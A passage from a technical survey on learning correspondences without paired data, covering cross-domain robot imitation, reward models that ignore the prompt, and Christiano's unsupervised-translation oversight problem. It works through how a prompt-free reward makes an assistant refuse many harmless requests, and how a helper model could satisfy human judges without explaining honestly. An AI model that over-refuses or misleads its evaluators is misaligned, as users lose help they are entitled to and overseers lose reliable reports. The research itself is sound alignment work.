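3. A map g turns that action into one of the robot's own.

They describe each body and task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which specifies the states, the actions, how actions change the state and which outcomes earn a reward. A valid correspondence must match actions that are optimal for the person with actions that are optimal for the robot, and acting before translating must lead to the same state as translating before acting. With a valid correspondence, the three steps produce optimal behavior on the task.

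Usually more than one correspondence is valid, and additional tasks help narrow them down. Suppose a person and a robot each move from corner to corner of their own square room, clockwise or counterclockwise. In clockwise order, the person's corners are A, B, C and D, and the robot's are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The intended correspondence matches 1 with A, 2 with B, and so on. The movements alone allow eight correspondences, which are the four rotations and four reflections of a square.

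| Shared tasks | Valid correspondences |
|---|---|
| none | 8 |
| go to A / go to 1 | 2 |
| go to A / go to 1, and go to C / go to 3 | 2 |
| go to A / go to 1, and go to B / go to 2 | 1 |

After one task, two correspondences remain possible, the intended one and its mirror image, which matches 2 with D and 4 with B. Adding a task for the opposite corner does not rule out the mirror image, because the mirror image leaves that corner in place too. Adding a task for a neighboring corner does rule it out. Kim and colleagues describe the correspondences that are valid for every shared task as an intersection, which they expect to shrink as tasks are added. The example shows that whether it shrinks also depends on which tasks are added.

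A robot that learned the mirror image would perform its training tasks perfectly. Its error would appear only when a person demonstrated going to B and the robot went to corner 4. The theorem of Kim and colleagues guarantees that solutions to their ideal training problem are valid correspondences for the training tasks, but not that they include the one a new task needs.

Their system uses a separate discriminator for each task, so the task names work like the shared labels in unpaired translation. Someone has to know that both recordings show the same task, but doesn't have to match individual moments in them. In a test with two views of the same robot arm, the average error of the learned state map was 0.092, compared with 5.12 for the best alternative. Several alternatives first tried to match demonstrations moment by moment, which worked badly because some demonstrations lasted twice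 as long as others. No method can find a full correspondence if the task depends on a movement that the robot cannot make.

### Keeping the beginning and end apart

Raychaudhuri, Paul and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-domain Imitation from Observations*, study the harder case in which the learner has a different body from the demonstrator and no record of the demonstrator's actions. They note that an adversarial loss on transitions alone can match the demonstrator's states to a random permutation of the learner's. With CycleGAN's round-trip penalty added, training can still match transitions at the start of a task to transitions at the end.

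They therefore train a network for each body to estimate how close a state is to the end of its task. A state t steps into a demonstration of length H has the target value γ^(H−t), which rises to 1 at the final state. Training then penalizes the translation if it changes this value. The table gives the learner's reward as a share of an expert's, averaged over ten runs.

| Demonstrator and learner | CycleGAN | New method without task progress | New method |
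|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, seen from another viewpoint | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| Same, but the new task is writing | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Arm with twice the friction | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Three-joint arm to two-joint arm | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Six-legged to four-legged robot | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Four-legged robot to two-legged "cheetah" | 0.80 | 0.43 | 1.00 |

Adding the progress signal improved the result in every row, though results without it varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.50 in the last two rows. The signal cannot correct every error, however. Corners B and D are equally far from a goal at A, so a mirror image that swaps them leaves all the progress values the same. Additional tasks with different goals can rule out the mirror image, and Raychaudhuri and colleagues found that more training tasks generally improved the learned policy.

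### Comparing the shape of behavior

Another approach needs no demonstrations by the learner's own body. It compares distances within each body's behavior, so nobody has to define a distance between a person's knee and a robot's wheel. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which also appeared in the matching of cells by their signals, makes this precise. Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, use the form

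GW² = min_u Σ |d_E(x, x′) − d_A(y, y′)|² · u(x, y) · u(x′, y′).

Here x and x′ are state-action pairs of the demonstrator, y and y′ are those of the learner, and d_E and d_A measure distance within each set. The coupling u specifies how strongly each x matches each y, and the sum runs over all x, x′, y and y′. If x matches y and x′ matches y′, the distance from x to x′ should equal the distance from y to y′.

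When GW compares only positions, it cannot distinguish moving forward from moving backward. For example, a demonstrator moves through positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line, whose pairwise distances are 1, 2 and 3. A learner that starts at 5 reproduces these distances exactly by moving through either 6 and 8 or 4 and 2, so GW is zero in both cases.

This limitation appears in the method's main theorem. Suppose distance-preserving maps connect the two bodies' states and actions and also preserve rewards, transitions and starting positions. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a policy with the lowest GW distance to an optimal demonstrator is then isometric to an optimal policy for the learner, meaning that some distance-preserving map turns one into the other. The learner's policy may still not be optimal, because it could be a mirror image or rotation of what the learner should do.

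Fickinger and colleagues trained each learner on a single demonstration, with GW as its only source of reward. In their first test, the learner's maze was a reflection of the demonstrator's. Because of the maze's shape, every policy isometric to an optimal one was also optimal, and the learner reached the goal. In the second test, the demonstration showed a pendulum swinging up, and the learner controlled a pole attached to a moving cart. It learned to swing the pole up, even though its states and actions had five dimensions and the pendulum's had three.

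In the third test, a simulated two-legged walker learned from a running cheetah. Depending on the random seed used in training, the walker moved either forward like the cheetah or backward. Fickinger and colleagues had expected this, since running forward and running backward belong to the same isometry class. They suggest trying several seeds to find an optimal policy. This works if someone can recognize the right policy, which is easy to do by watching a walker, but the information about direction then comes from the person who chooses between the runs.

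A little outside reward can supply the same information. In another maze test, the learner also received a reward for reaching the end, which was too rare for a standard method to learn from it alone. With this reward, the GW learner did about as well as one that had a demonstration from its own maze. Using the order of events might also help, since GW as defined here ignores it.

A large GW distance can also show that no good correspondence exists. *TERRA* (2026) defines distances between state-action pairs by where they lead and how much reward they earn. Under its assumptions, every admissible correspondence between two environments has a worst-case error of at least half their GW distance. A distance of zero does not identify the intended correspondence, because its mirror image may fit perfectly too.

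### How recent robot systems supply the pairing

For learning across different bodies, *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* lists one main alternative to GW, keypoint-guided transport, which starts from some known correspondences. Several robot systems from 2026 also take the correspondences from an outside source. *UniLatent* renders computer models of two robot arms in simulation to produce matching images, without any demonstrations by the second robot. *LACE* matches each part of a humanlike robot hand to its anatomical counterpart in a human hand.

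*BATCH* (2026) pairs human and robot recordings that show the same behavior. On two real manipulation tasks, this pairing and a training objective that transfers between the two bodies each improved the results. The method may struggle when people and robots use different strategies or do things in a different order, because a moment in one recording may then have no match in the other.

Transport has been less successful at inferring the pairing in such systems. *AtomEgo* (2026) added a transport loss that pulled a model's internal representations of human and robot movements together when the hands followed similar paths. Although the training data for this step showed people and robots doing the same tasks, the loss did not improve control and caused the largest drop in performance under conditions unlike those in training. This is one design on one robot model, but it shows that making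 two distributions more alike can make the resulting behavior worse.

### What the pairs leave open

Even a complete record of states and actions determines the policy only where the demonstrator went. For a state with zero occupancy, the formula for recovering the policy divides zero by zero. Suppose that in every recording of the driver at the traffic light, a pedestrian was crossing whenever the light was red and never when it was green. Two simple rules fit every pair:

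| Light | Pedestrian crossing | In the recordings? | "Brake at red" | "Brake for pedestrians" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | yes | yes | brake | brake |
| Green | no | yes | drive | drive |
| Red | no | no | brake | drive |
| Green | yes | no | drive | brake |

Both rules have zero training loss and the same occupancy measure, so neither cloning nor a discriminator can distinguish them. More recordings of the same kind would not help, but one recording of the driver waiting at a red light with no pedestrians around would rule out braking only for pedestrians. The demonstrator presumably also brakes for a pedestrian when the light is green, so neither rule fully describes the demonstrator's behavior. With 20 unrecorded states and two possible actions in each, 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 deterministic policies fit the recordings equally well.

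Rare states can also be missing from the data by chance. If the driver is in a particular state one time in a thousand, that state is absent from 1,000 independent samples with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 5,000 samples, the probability falls to 0.7%. More data helps here because the demonstrator does visit the state.

Adversarial imitation limits the accumulation of errors that affects cloning. A learner that drifts into unfamiliar states earns less reward, so it learns to stay near the demonstrator's usual path. But if road works force the car off that path, the demonstrations still do not determine what it should do.

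Language models have the same problem with their own text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model always continues a response that a demonstrator began, but in use it continues what it has written itself. On-policy methods therefore also train on the model's own responses. One of them, SPIN, trains the model to prefer a demonstrator's response to its own. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the method retains the pairing between prompts and responses.

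Zeng and colleagues instead train a separate reward model r(x, y), which scores a response y to a prompt x. They alternate between two steps:

1. Adjust the reward model to score the demonstrator's responses higher than the language model's own.
2. Adjust the language model to earn higher scores, while keeping it close to the model from which training started.

This resembles adversarial imitation, with the reward model r as the discriminator. Because r receives the prompt, it can give a low score to a response that would be good for a different prompt.

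Zeng and colleagues tested the method on a 1-billion-parameter model trained to summarize posts and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on general conversations. In comparisons judged by ChatGPT, their method won more often than supervised fine-tuning or SPIN. All three methods used only demonstrations, so the choice of method affected what the models learned from them.

They also prove that their ideal objective can be estimated from N demonstrations with an error of order 1/√N. This guarantee covers only the average over prompts like those in the data, so it doesn't extend to other kinds of prompts, such as the unrelated requests on which the insecure-code models differed.

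## Does preference training make a model's output depend on the prompt in the right way?

Demonstrations give each prompt one good response but do not rank the alternatives. Preference training adds a ranking. It fits a reward model to people's comparisons of two responses, then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. Every comparison includes its prompt, but the usual training loss can fall almost to zero even if the reward model ignores the prompt. In that case, preference training can change how common different responses are, but it adds no information about which prompts they suit.

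### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and the gap between two scores determines how often people should choose one response over the other:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Under the formula, two responses with equal scores each win half the time, and a response that scores 2 points higher than the other wins 88% of the time. Training minimizes the negative log of the probability that the formula assigns to people's actual choices. Raising the chosen response's lead from 0 to 2 points therefore cuts the loss on that comparison from 0.69 to 0.13.

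If the formula is right and people compare the same two responses to a prompt many times, their choices determine the gap between the two scores. For example, a response that wins 88% of the time must score 2 points higher. The choices determine the scores only up to a constant for each prompt, because adding the same amount to the score of every response to that prompt leaves the gaps unchanged.

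To see what a comparison can reveal, suppose a score has three parts:

r(x, y) = c(x) + b(y) + m(x, y).

Here c(x) depends on the prompt alone, b(y) on the response alone, and m(x, y) on how well the two fit together. Mao and colleagues call the part that depends only on the response the prompt-free reward. Different comparisons cancel different parts:

| Comparison | What cancels | What remains |
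|---|---|---|
| Two responses to one prompt | c(x) | b(y) and m(x, y) |
| One response under two prompts | b(y) | c(x) and m(x, y) |
| Two responses to two different prompts | nothing | all three parts |

Preference data consist almost entirely of the kind in the first row, whereas the salary comparisons used in uncoupled regression rank inputs.

### When a prompt-only term matters

The prompt-only term c(x) does no harm when a developer uses the reward model to rank responses to one prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) shows that it matters when developers select training data by keeping the highest-scoring responses across many prompts. Adding 5 points to the score of every response to one prompt could bring all of them into the selection, including the bad ones.

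The test used six reward models and 378 prompts, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Keeping the top 30% of responses by reward model score gave an average human rating between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting each prompt's average score, calculated on a separate set of responses, left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

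Training on ratings can determine c(x), because a rating applies to a single response. In another experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained some models to match each prompt's average rating and others to match only the differences between ratings within a prompt. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models trained to match averages selected responses rated 0.12 points higher on average, but ranked responses within a prompt slightly less accurately (75.3% against 76.1%).

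### Why the loss can fall without the prompt

The prompt-free part b(y) does not cancel in ordinary preference data, and it can account for every choice. Mao and colleagues point out that there are far more possible responses than any dataset contains, so different examples usually contain different pairs.

Suppose each response in the data appears with only one prompt, and call that prompt x_y. For any reward model r that uses the prompt, define a new score

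s(y) = r(x_y, y).

This score depends only on the response, but it equals r on every training example, so it has the same loss. The training loss therefore can't show whether a reward model uses the prompt. A real network would not memorize a separate score for each response, but it could reduce its loss by learning that people tend to choose longer, more confident or better-formatted responses.

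Reusing the same responses under another prompt can remove this freedom. Suppose the responses are "Paris" and "Lyon". Paris should win when the prompt asks for the capital of France, and Lyon should win when it asks which city lies where the Rhône meets the Saône. If a prompt-free reward scores Paris d points above Lyon, its total loss on the two comparisons is

log(1 + e^(−d)) + log(1 + e^d).

The loss is smallest at d = 0, where it is 0.69 per comparison, the same as guessing. A reward model that uses the prompt can bring both losses close to zero.

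### What a prompt-free reward does to the language model

After training the reward model, developers usually adjust the language model to earn high scores while staying close to a reference model, the model from which preference training starts. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, write the standard objective as

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref),

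averaged over prompts. Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives response y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model, and KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A larger β keeps the two models closer together.

The best possible π follows in four steps:

1. For each prompt, define π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.
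2. Taking logarithms gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).
3. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π*).
4. The first term does not depend on π, and the KL term is zero only when π = π*. The best model is therefore π*.

If the reward is prompt-free, r(x, y) is just r(y), so the trained model is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(y)/β). The prompt now appears only in the reference model's probability. For any two responses,

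π(y₁|x)/π(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

Training multiplies the odds of y₁ against y₂ by the same factor for every prompt.

Suppose the reference model refuses 60% of dangerous requests and 10% of harmless ones. Suppose also that all refusals count as one response, all other replies count as another, and the prompt-free reward multiplies the odds of refusal by 4. For dangerous requests, the odds rise from 1.5 to 6, so the refusal rate rises from 60% to 86%. For harmless requests, the odds rise from 1/9 to 4/9, so the refusal rate rises from 10% to 31%.

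The table also shows other factors. The last column assumes, as in the three-request example, that a third of all requests are dangerous.

| Odds of refusal multiplied by | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | All requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference model) | 60% | 10% | 27% |
| 1.57 | 70% | 15% | 33% |
| 4 | 86% | 31% | 49% |
| 16 | 96% | 64% | 75% |

In every row, the odds of refusal are 13.5 times as high for a dangerous request as for a harmless one. The reference model had already learned that distinction, and the prompt-free reward does not change it. In the second row, the overall refusal rate matches the intended one-third, but the assistant complies with 30% of dangerous requests and refuses 15% of harmless ones.

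A reward that depends on the prompt could multiply the odds of refusal by 4 for dangerous requests and divide them by 4 for harmless ones. The assistant would then refuse 86% of dangerous requests and 3% of harmless ones.

The example is too pessimistic in one respect. Bomb-building instructions are recognizable without the request that led to them, so a reward that ignores the prompt could still score them below a refusal and a poem above a refusal. That would also produce rates of 86% and 3%. Such a reward fails when the same words are right for one prompt and wrong for another. "Yes, you can take those together" is good advice about some pairs of medicines but could kill someone who asked about others.

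### What happens when researchers swap the prompt

Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model, on two datasets used to train it. They kept each pair of responses but replaced the prompt with others drawn at random. The gaps between the responses' scores stayed centered near their original values. Two explanations of photosynthesis are about equally useless to someone who asked for a poem, so an ideal reward model would give them similar scores regardless of the original gap.

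Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used a different test and found that the prompt had a much stronger effect. They scored each response under its own prompt and under four random ones. In six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the response's own prompt gave the highest score for 88% to 99% of responses, while chance would give 20%. The average score fell by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations under the random prompts. It fell less, by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations, under related prompts that asked for something else.

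A term that depends only on the prompt could not explain this result. When the researchers replaced every response with the same generic reply, the original prompt won only about 20% of the time.

The two findings would be compatible even if the models were the same. Suppose two responses score 5 and 3 under their own prompt, and 1 and −1 under a random prompt. Both scores fall by 4 points because neither response fits the new prompt, but the gap between them is still 2. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the fall in scores, while Mao and colleagues measured gaps, which stay the same when both scores fall equally.

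Preference training can discourage irrelevant responses even if the prompt has little effect on the difference in score between two relevant ones. A language model that answered a request for a poem with facts about photosynthesis would earn a low score. But staying on topic is only a small part of following a prompt, and the choice between two relevant responses may depend mostly on features such as their length.

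The training loss also seems to affect how much a reward model uses the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise similar 1.7-billion-parameter models either on ratings or with the Bradley–Terry loss. Replacing the prompt with a random wrong one lowered scores by about 2.8 standard deviations after training on ratings and 2.0 after Bradley–Terry training. Their formula does not predict this difference, and they did not test it in larger models.

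### Choosing solutions without the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested a reward model with and without the prompt. A 7-billion-parameter language model wrote 16 solutions to each mathematics problem. The reward model then chose the solution it scored highest, first with the problem shown and then without it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

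| Benchmark | No selection | Best of 16, with question | Best of 16, without question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 83.2 | 85.4 | 86.0 |
| GSM8K | 95.7 | 96.9 | 96.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.2 | 45.0 | 45.3 |
| Minerva Math | 37.5 | 38.6 | 37.1 |
| Average | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 |

Selection improved the average by 2.1 points with the question and 1.7 without it, so most of the benefit did not require the question. But removing the question eliminated two-thirds of the benefit on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and all of it on Minerva Math. On the other two benchmarks, results were slightly better without the question. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, since 0.6 points on MATH500 is three problems.

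These reward models were trained on solutions labeled correct or incorrect, not on preferences, so the cancellation in the Bradley–Terry formula cannot explain the result. But training on labels has a similar weakness if each solution appears with only one question, because a model can learn what correct solutions look like without learning to check whether they answer the question.

Pairing a solution with a different question changed the reward model's score more than removing the question did, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed it most, especially on GSM8K. The reward model therefore did use the question when it was available.

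A likely reason is that a solution often reveals its question. If a solution begins "Tom has 5 apples and buys 3 more", removing the question loses little information, but changing the 5 in the question to 7 creates a contradiction. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly measure whether the text they are given is consistent. That is useful, but a solution that starts from a misreading of the question and contains no other errors is also internally consistent, so the mistake can be found only by comparing the solution with the question.

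*RMGAP* (2026) uses a harder test, in which the right ranking changes with the prompt. Each test item has four responses to the same underlying request, written in different styles, and a prompt to suit each style. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a longer, casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward that ignored the prompt would always rank the same response first, so it could be right for only one of the four prompts. Three reward models from the widely used Skywork family averaged between 65% and 70%, so they clearly used the prompts, but they often failed to favor the response that suited the prompt.

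### Depending on the wrong part of the prompt

A model that depends more on the prompt is not always better. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tests whether a reward model scores the same response differently when only a person's race or gender in the prompt changes. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt and kept only those whose wording did not need to change with the person's race or gender. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B gave systematically higher scores under the white and male versions of the prompts.

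If every response to the white version of a prompt scored half a point higher, the difference would depend only on the prompt and would cancel during training. But the researchers also found that responses scored higher when paired with the version of the prompt the language model had written them for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. This bonus does not cancel, because it favors some responses to a prompt over others. GRPO, a training method that compares several responses to one prompt, would therefore reward a language model for writing differently for men and women.

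Tests that swap random prompts would count this sensitivity as evidence that the reward model uses the prompt. To find out whether it uses the prompt correctly, someone has to decide which changes to the prompt should affect the response, such as adding a request for a short answer, and which usually should not, such as changing the user's race.

### Separating out the prompt-free reward

Mao and colleagues try to reduce the prompt-free reward during training. They split the gap between two responses as

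Δr(x, y₁, y₂) = Δr₁(x, y₁, y₂) + Δr₂(y₁, y₂),

where Δr₂ is the prompt-free part and Δr₁ is the rest. Many splits satisfy this equation, so they choose the Δr₂ for which

E[σ(Δr(x, y₁, y₂) − Δr₂(y₁, y₂))] = 1/2.

The average is over prompts that could have led to the two responses. After subtracting Δr₂, the remaining score favors neither response when the prompt is unknown. Suppose two prompts are equally likely, and the gap is 3 under one and 1 under the other. Then Δr₂ = 2, which leaves prompt-related gaps of 1 and −1. The left side of the equation always falls as Δr₂ rises, so binary search can find Δr₂ without training another model.

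The result depends on which other prompts count as plausible. Mao and colleagues sample prompts from the dataset and give more weight to those that make the responses more probable. If only one prompt could have led to a pair, the formula would assign the whole gap to Δr₂, even if the reward model had used the prompt correctly. The researchers warn that a sum of two parts may not describe every reward model, so they do not use Δr₁ directly as a score.

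Instead, they use Δr₂ to choose which comparisons to train on first. At each step, they split a batch into comparisons with small and large prompt-free gaps in favor of the chosen response, train on those with small gaps, and return the rest to the dataset for possible later use. If a reward model already favors a chosen response because of its length, for instance, training on that comparison would mostly strengthen the model's preference for length.

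In one test, the chosen response was the longer one in 80% of the training comparisons. Mao and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench, where a reward model has to give the better of two responses a higher score. Their method raised the average from 50.6% to 55.8% for a model with 1 billion parameters. With ordinary preference data and larger models, the results were these:

| Reward model | Standard training | RRM | Mao and colleagues |
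|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| Mistral-7B | 66% | 70% | 75% |

A reward model trained with the new method also selected better responses. When it chose the best of 32 responses from Llama-3-8B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 44.7%, compared with 35.8% for standard training and 41.1% for RRM, an earlier method that adds constructed pairs of prompts and responses to the training data.

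These are large gains, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from using the prompt. RewardBench compares two responses to the same prompt, so a better prompt-free reward can also raise the score, for example by penalizing false statements or faulty code.

### Reversing the preference

The Paris and Lyon example suggests a more direct remedy, reusing responses under prompts that reverse the preference. Mao and colleagues note that which of two responses is better may depend on the prompt. They built such data by adding an instruction to an existing prompt. If people had chosen the longer response, the added instruction was to make the response "as short as possible", so the shorter one became the right choice. If people had chosen the shorter response, the instruction was to make it as long as possible.

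They applied this change to a random half of the comparisons in a dataset of Reddit posts and replies. With standard training on this mixture, the reward model averaged 46.4% on RewardBench, compared with 52.0% when trained only on the original data and 50% for guessing on pairs. When trained on the same mixture with the method of Mao and colleagues, it averaged 51.6%.

Mao and colleagues found that standard training led to a strong prompt-free preference for the responses that people had originally rejected, even though a prompt-free reward cannot satisfy both a comparison and its exact reversal. The new comparisons were much easier to learn than the original ones because length settled them, whereas the original choices depended on the content of the replies. Mao and colleagues' method gave priority to the original comparisons and so mostly preserved what the model learned from them.

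Even so, it did slightly worse than training without the reversed comparisons. The experiment shows that the method can limit the damage from such data. Whether reversed comparisons can improve a reward model probably depends on how varied they are, since the model learns little about other prompts from a single added instruction about length.

### Recovering the prompt from the response

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a good response should reveal what the prompt asked for. They train a decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from the response alone. The decoder's squared error is the semantic alignment score, s(x, y), so a lower score means a better match.

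The researchers trained the decoder on four responses to each of 20,000 prompts. The responses to one prompt share its subject but differ in length and tone, so the decoder should learn to ignore those differences. When the researchers rewrote good responses to be longer or more flattering, the decoder gave the original a better score 87.7% of the time. A decoder trained on the same number of responses, but with only one for each of 80,000 prompts, did so 83.3% of the time.

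The score then changes the Bradley–Terry loss to

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) + k · (s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂))),

where y₁ is the chosen response and k is a positive constant. If y₁ matches the prompt better, the second difference is negative, and the reward model has to widen its own gap to achieve the same loss. The change therefore pushes the reward r toward responses from which the decoder can recover the prompt.

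For a reward model with 9 billion parameters, RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. With 2 billion parameters, it rose from 72.5% to 74.5%, though RRM scored slightly higher, at 75.5%. Lu and colleagues also tested sensitivity to the prompt more directly, by comparing a long rewrite of a good response with an equally polished one that drifted off topic. The relevant version scored higher 50.0% of the time with standard training, no better than chance, and 64.2% of the time with the new method.

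A response can identify its prompt and still be wrong, just as a translation can be cycle-consistent and still be wrong. "The capital of France is Lyon" identifies its question as clearly as the correct answer does. On ordinary comparisons, the decoder alone gave the chosen response a better score only 48.7% of the time. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that their score adds information to human preferences instead of repeating them, but it also means that the score cannot replace those preferences.

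Refusals also cause difficulty because a bare refusal contains almost no information about the request, while instructions for building a bomb reveal it completely. Lu and colleagues therefore turn off the extra term when the chosen response matches the prompt much worse than the rejected one. RewardBench accuracy on safety still fell from 89.7% to 88.2%.

Other remedies target only the response. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) changes the formatting, length or tone of a chosen response while keeping its content, then measures how much the reward model's gap changes. It gives comparisons with large changes less weight in training. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where style points toward the wrong response, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. This makes the prompt-free reward less superficial, but the test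 never changes the prompt, so a reward model could pass it without using the prompt.

### Learning from separate sets of good and bad responses

Some datasets consist of a set of good responses and a separate set of bad ones, without two responses to the same prompt. Researchers call such data "unpaired", though the word has a different meaning in unpaired translation. Here, each response still comes with its own prompt, and only the good and bad responses are not matched to each other.

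Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, developed a method called AOT for this situation. It trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model, and gives each example a score:

u(x, y) = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The score is positive if training has made the response more probable for its prompt, and negative if training has made it less probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for paired data, trains the model to give the good response to each prompt a higher score than the bad one. AOT instead compares the distribution of scores over all the good examples with the distribution over all the bad ones. It trains the model to make every percentile of the good scores at least as high as the same percentile of the bad scores, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance.

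With equal numbers of good and bad examples, the calculation takes three steps:

1. Sort the scores of the good examples from lowest to highest, and do the same for the bad ones.
2. Match the lowest good score with the lowest bad score, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on.
3. Penalize each match according to how far the good score falls short of the bad one, using a smooth function.

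AOT compares two distributions of scores, where each score is a single number that depends on both a response and its prompt. Because the scores are single numbers, sorting them gives the optimal transport matching for any convex penalty. AOT doesn't match the model's output distribution to Q or transport prompts to responses. If someone shuffled the prompts among the good responses, the scores would change and AOT would train the model on the wrong pairs.

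The condition on the distributions is weaker than a condition on each prompt. Suppose there are two prompts, each with a good and a bad response:

| Prompt | Score of good response | Score of bad response |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 0 |

The sorted good scores are 1 and 3, and the sorted bad scores are 0 and 2, so the good examples dominate. But for prompt A, the good response scores 1 and the bad one scores 2, which means training raised the probability of the bad response more. This result satisfies AOT's condition, although DPO would penalize it heavily. Melnyk and colleagues prove that violations of dominance shrink on the order of n^(−1/2) as the number of examples n grows, but this guarantee does not cover the ranking for each prompt.

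In practice, ignoring the link between good and bad responses did no harm in their main test. They trained Merlinite-7B on UltraFeedback, a dataset with a good and a bad response to each of more than 60,000 prompts. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges responses, the results were these:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 17.1% |
| KTO, an earlier method for unpaired data | 24.9% |
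| DPO | 27.4% |
| AOT with pairs | 29.9% |
| AOT without pairs | 31.3% |

In this test, the good and bad responses came from the same prompts, which kept the two sets comparable. With truly unpaired data, the sets may contain different prompts. For two other datasets, Melnyk and colleagues added up each response's ratings and labeled it good if the total was above the median and bad otherwise. In one of these datasets, HelpSteer, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that about a quarter of the variation in helpfulness ratings lies between prompts. A response to a hard prompt may therefore be labeled bad even if it is the best one available, and training would then shift probability toward worse responses to that prompt.

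## Can meaning be matched across languages when nobody can check the translation?

Preference training needs judges who can tell whether a response suits its prompt. In *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a task for which no such judge exists. Suppose developers train a language model on plenty of text in both English and Klingon, which stands in for an alien language. Nobody speaks both languages, and no document exists in both. The model becomes fluent in each, so in some sense it has learned enough to translate between them. The problem is to find a training objective that makes it translate as well as it can and admit when it is unsure what a phrase means.

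Human feedback fails because a judge who can't read Klingon can reward only clear and plausible English. The judge's comparisons can therefore train only what the previous section called a prompt-free reward, even though each comparison includes the prompt.

Debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, does not easily solve the problem either. It works best when the debaters can break a disagreement into smaller questions that the judge can settle. Suppose one model claims that "qapla" means "great success" and the other that it means "minor success". They could cite passages that contain the word, but each passage is weak evidence, and to interpret it they would have to agree on what the rest of it means. Christiano adds that the models may be unable to make the case at all, just as a Spanish speaker cannot list all the sentences from which they learned a word's meaning.

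The same difficulty arises whenever a model's predictions rest on more data than a person can review. If a model predicts that a business plan will make money, its users can reject the prediction and perhaps fall behind competitors, or accept it and judge the model only by measured results. Hiring better-informed evaluators will not help once models learn things that no human knows.

### A helper that explains the text

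Christiano tentatively proposes to train a second model, the helper, alongside the first:

1. The helper explains Klingon phrases in English.
2. A person reads some Klingon text with these explanations and predicts the next word.
3. Training adjusts the helper to make the person's predictions more accurate.
4. A person then uses the helper to evaluate translations, and these judgments train a translator.

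The third step needs no bilingual speaker, because the text contains the right next word. But a helper can improve the predictions without explaining anything. One commenter imagined a list of fruit in which the next word is the Klingon for "pineapple". The helper could give the person that word, or it could invent a story about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza.

The proposal therefore depends on a correct prior, a judgment made in advance about which helpers are plausible. Christiano points out that without one, the helper could be another copy of the Klingon model. He knew of no credible way to write down a prior over complex programs, and he called the proposal a "vague hope".

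Another commenter replied that wrong explanations should lead to wrong predictions. Many do, but a consistent error can go undetected. If the helper swaps "north" and "south" everywhere, a reader who believes that a ship sailed south and must now return north will choose the same Klingon word as a reader with the right meanings. The swap becomes detectable only when the text connects a direction with something else, such as ice, that the helper has explained correctly.

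A third suggestion was that each debater write a complete English–Klingon dictionary, and the judge pick a random Klingon passage and decide which dictionary was more useful for understanding it. Christiano answered that this was close to his own proposal, but he would replace the dictionary with a model that answers questions, since a person with a Spanish–English dictionary is still a mediocre translator. He would measure usefulness by how well the model helps people predict the next word. He also conceded that he had been slightly too pessimistic about translation, and that a crude prior, under which the helper should mostly explain what terms mean, might be enough.

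He was less hopeful about asking the model to complete a sentence such as "The researchers analyzed the Klingon phrase and concluded it roughly means". A capable model would predict what human researchers would conclude, which may not be what the phrase means.

### Early successes with single words

Work on translating single words gave some reason for optimism. A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. Dar (2025) recounts in *mini-vec2vec* that in 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found similar shapes in the embeddings of different languages and used a small dictionary to learn a linear map from one language's embeddings to the other's. By 2017 several groups had replaced the dictionary with adversarial training.

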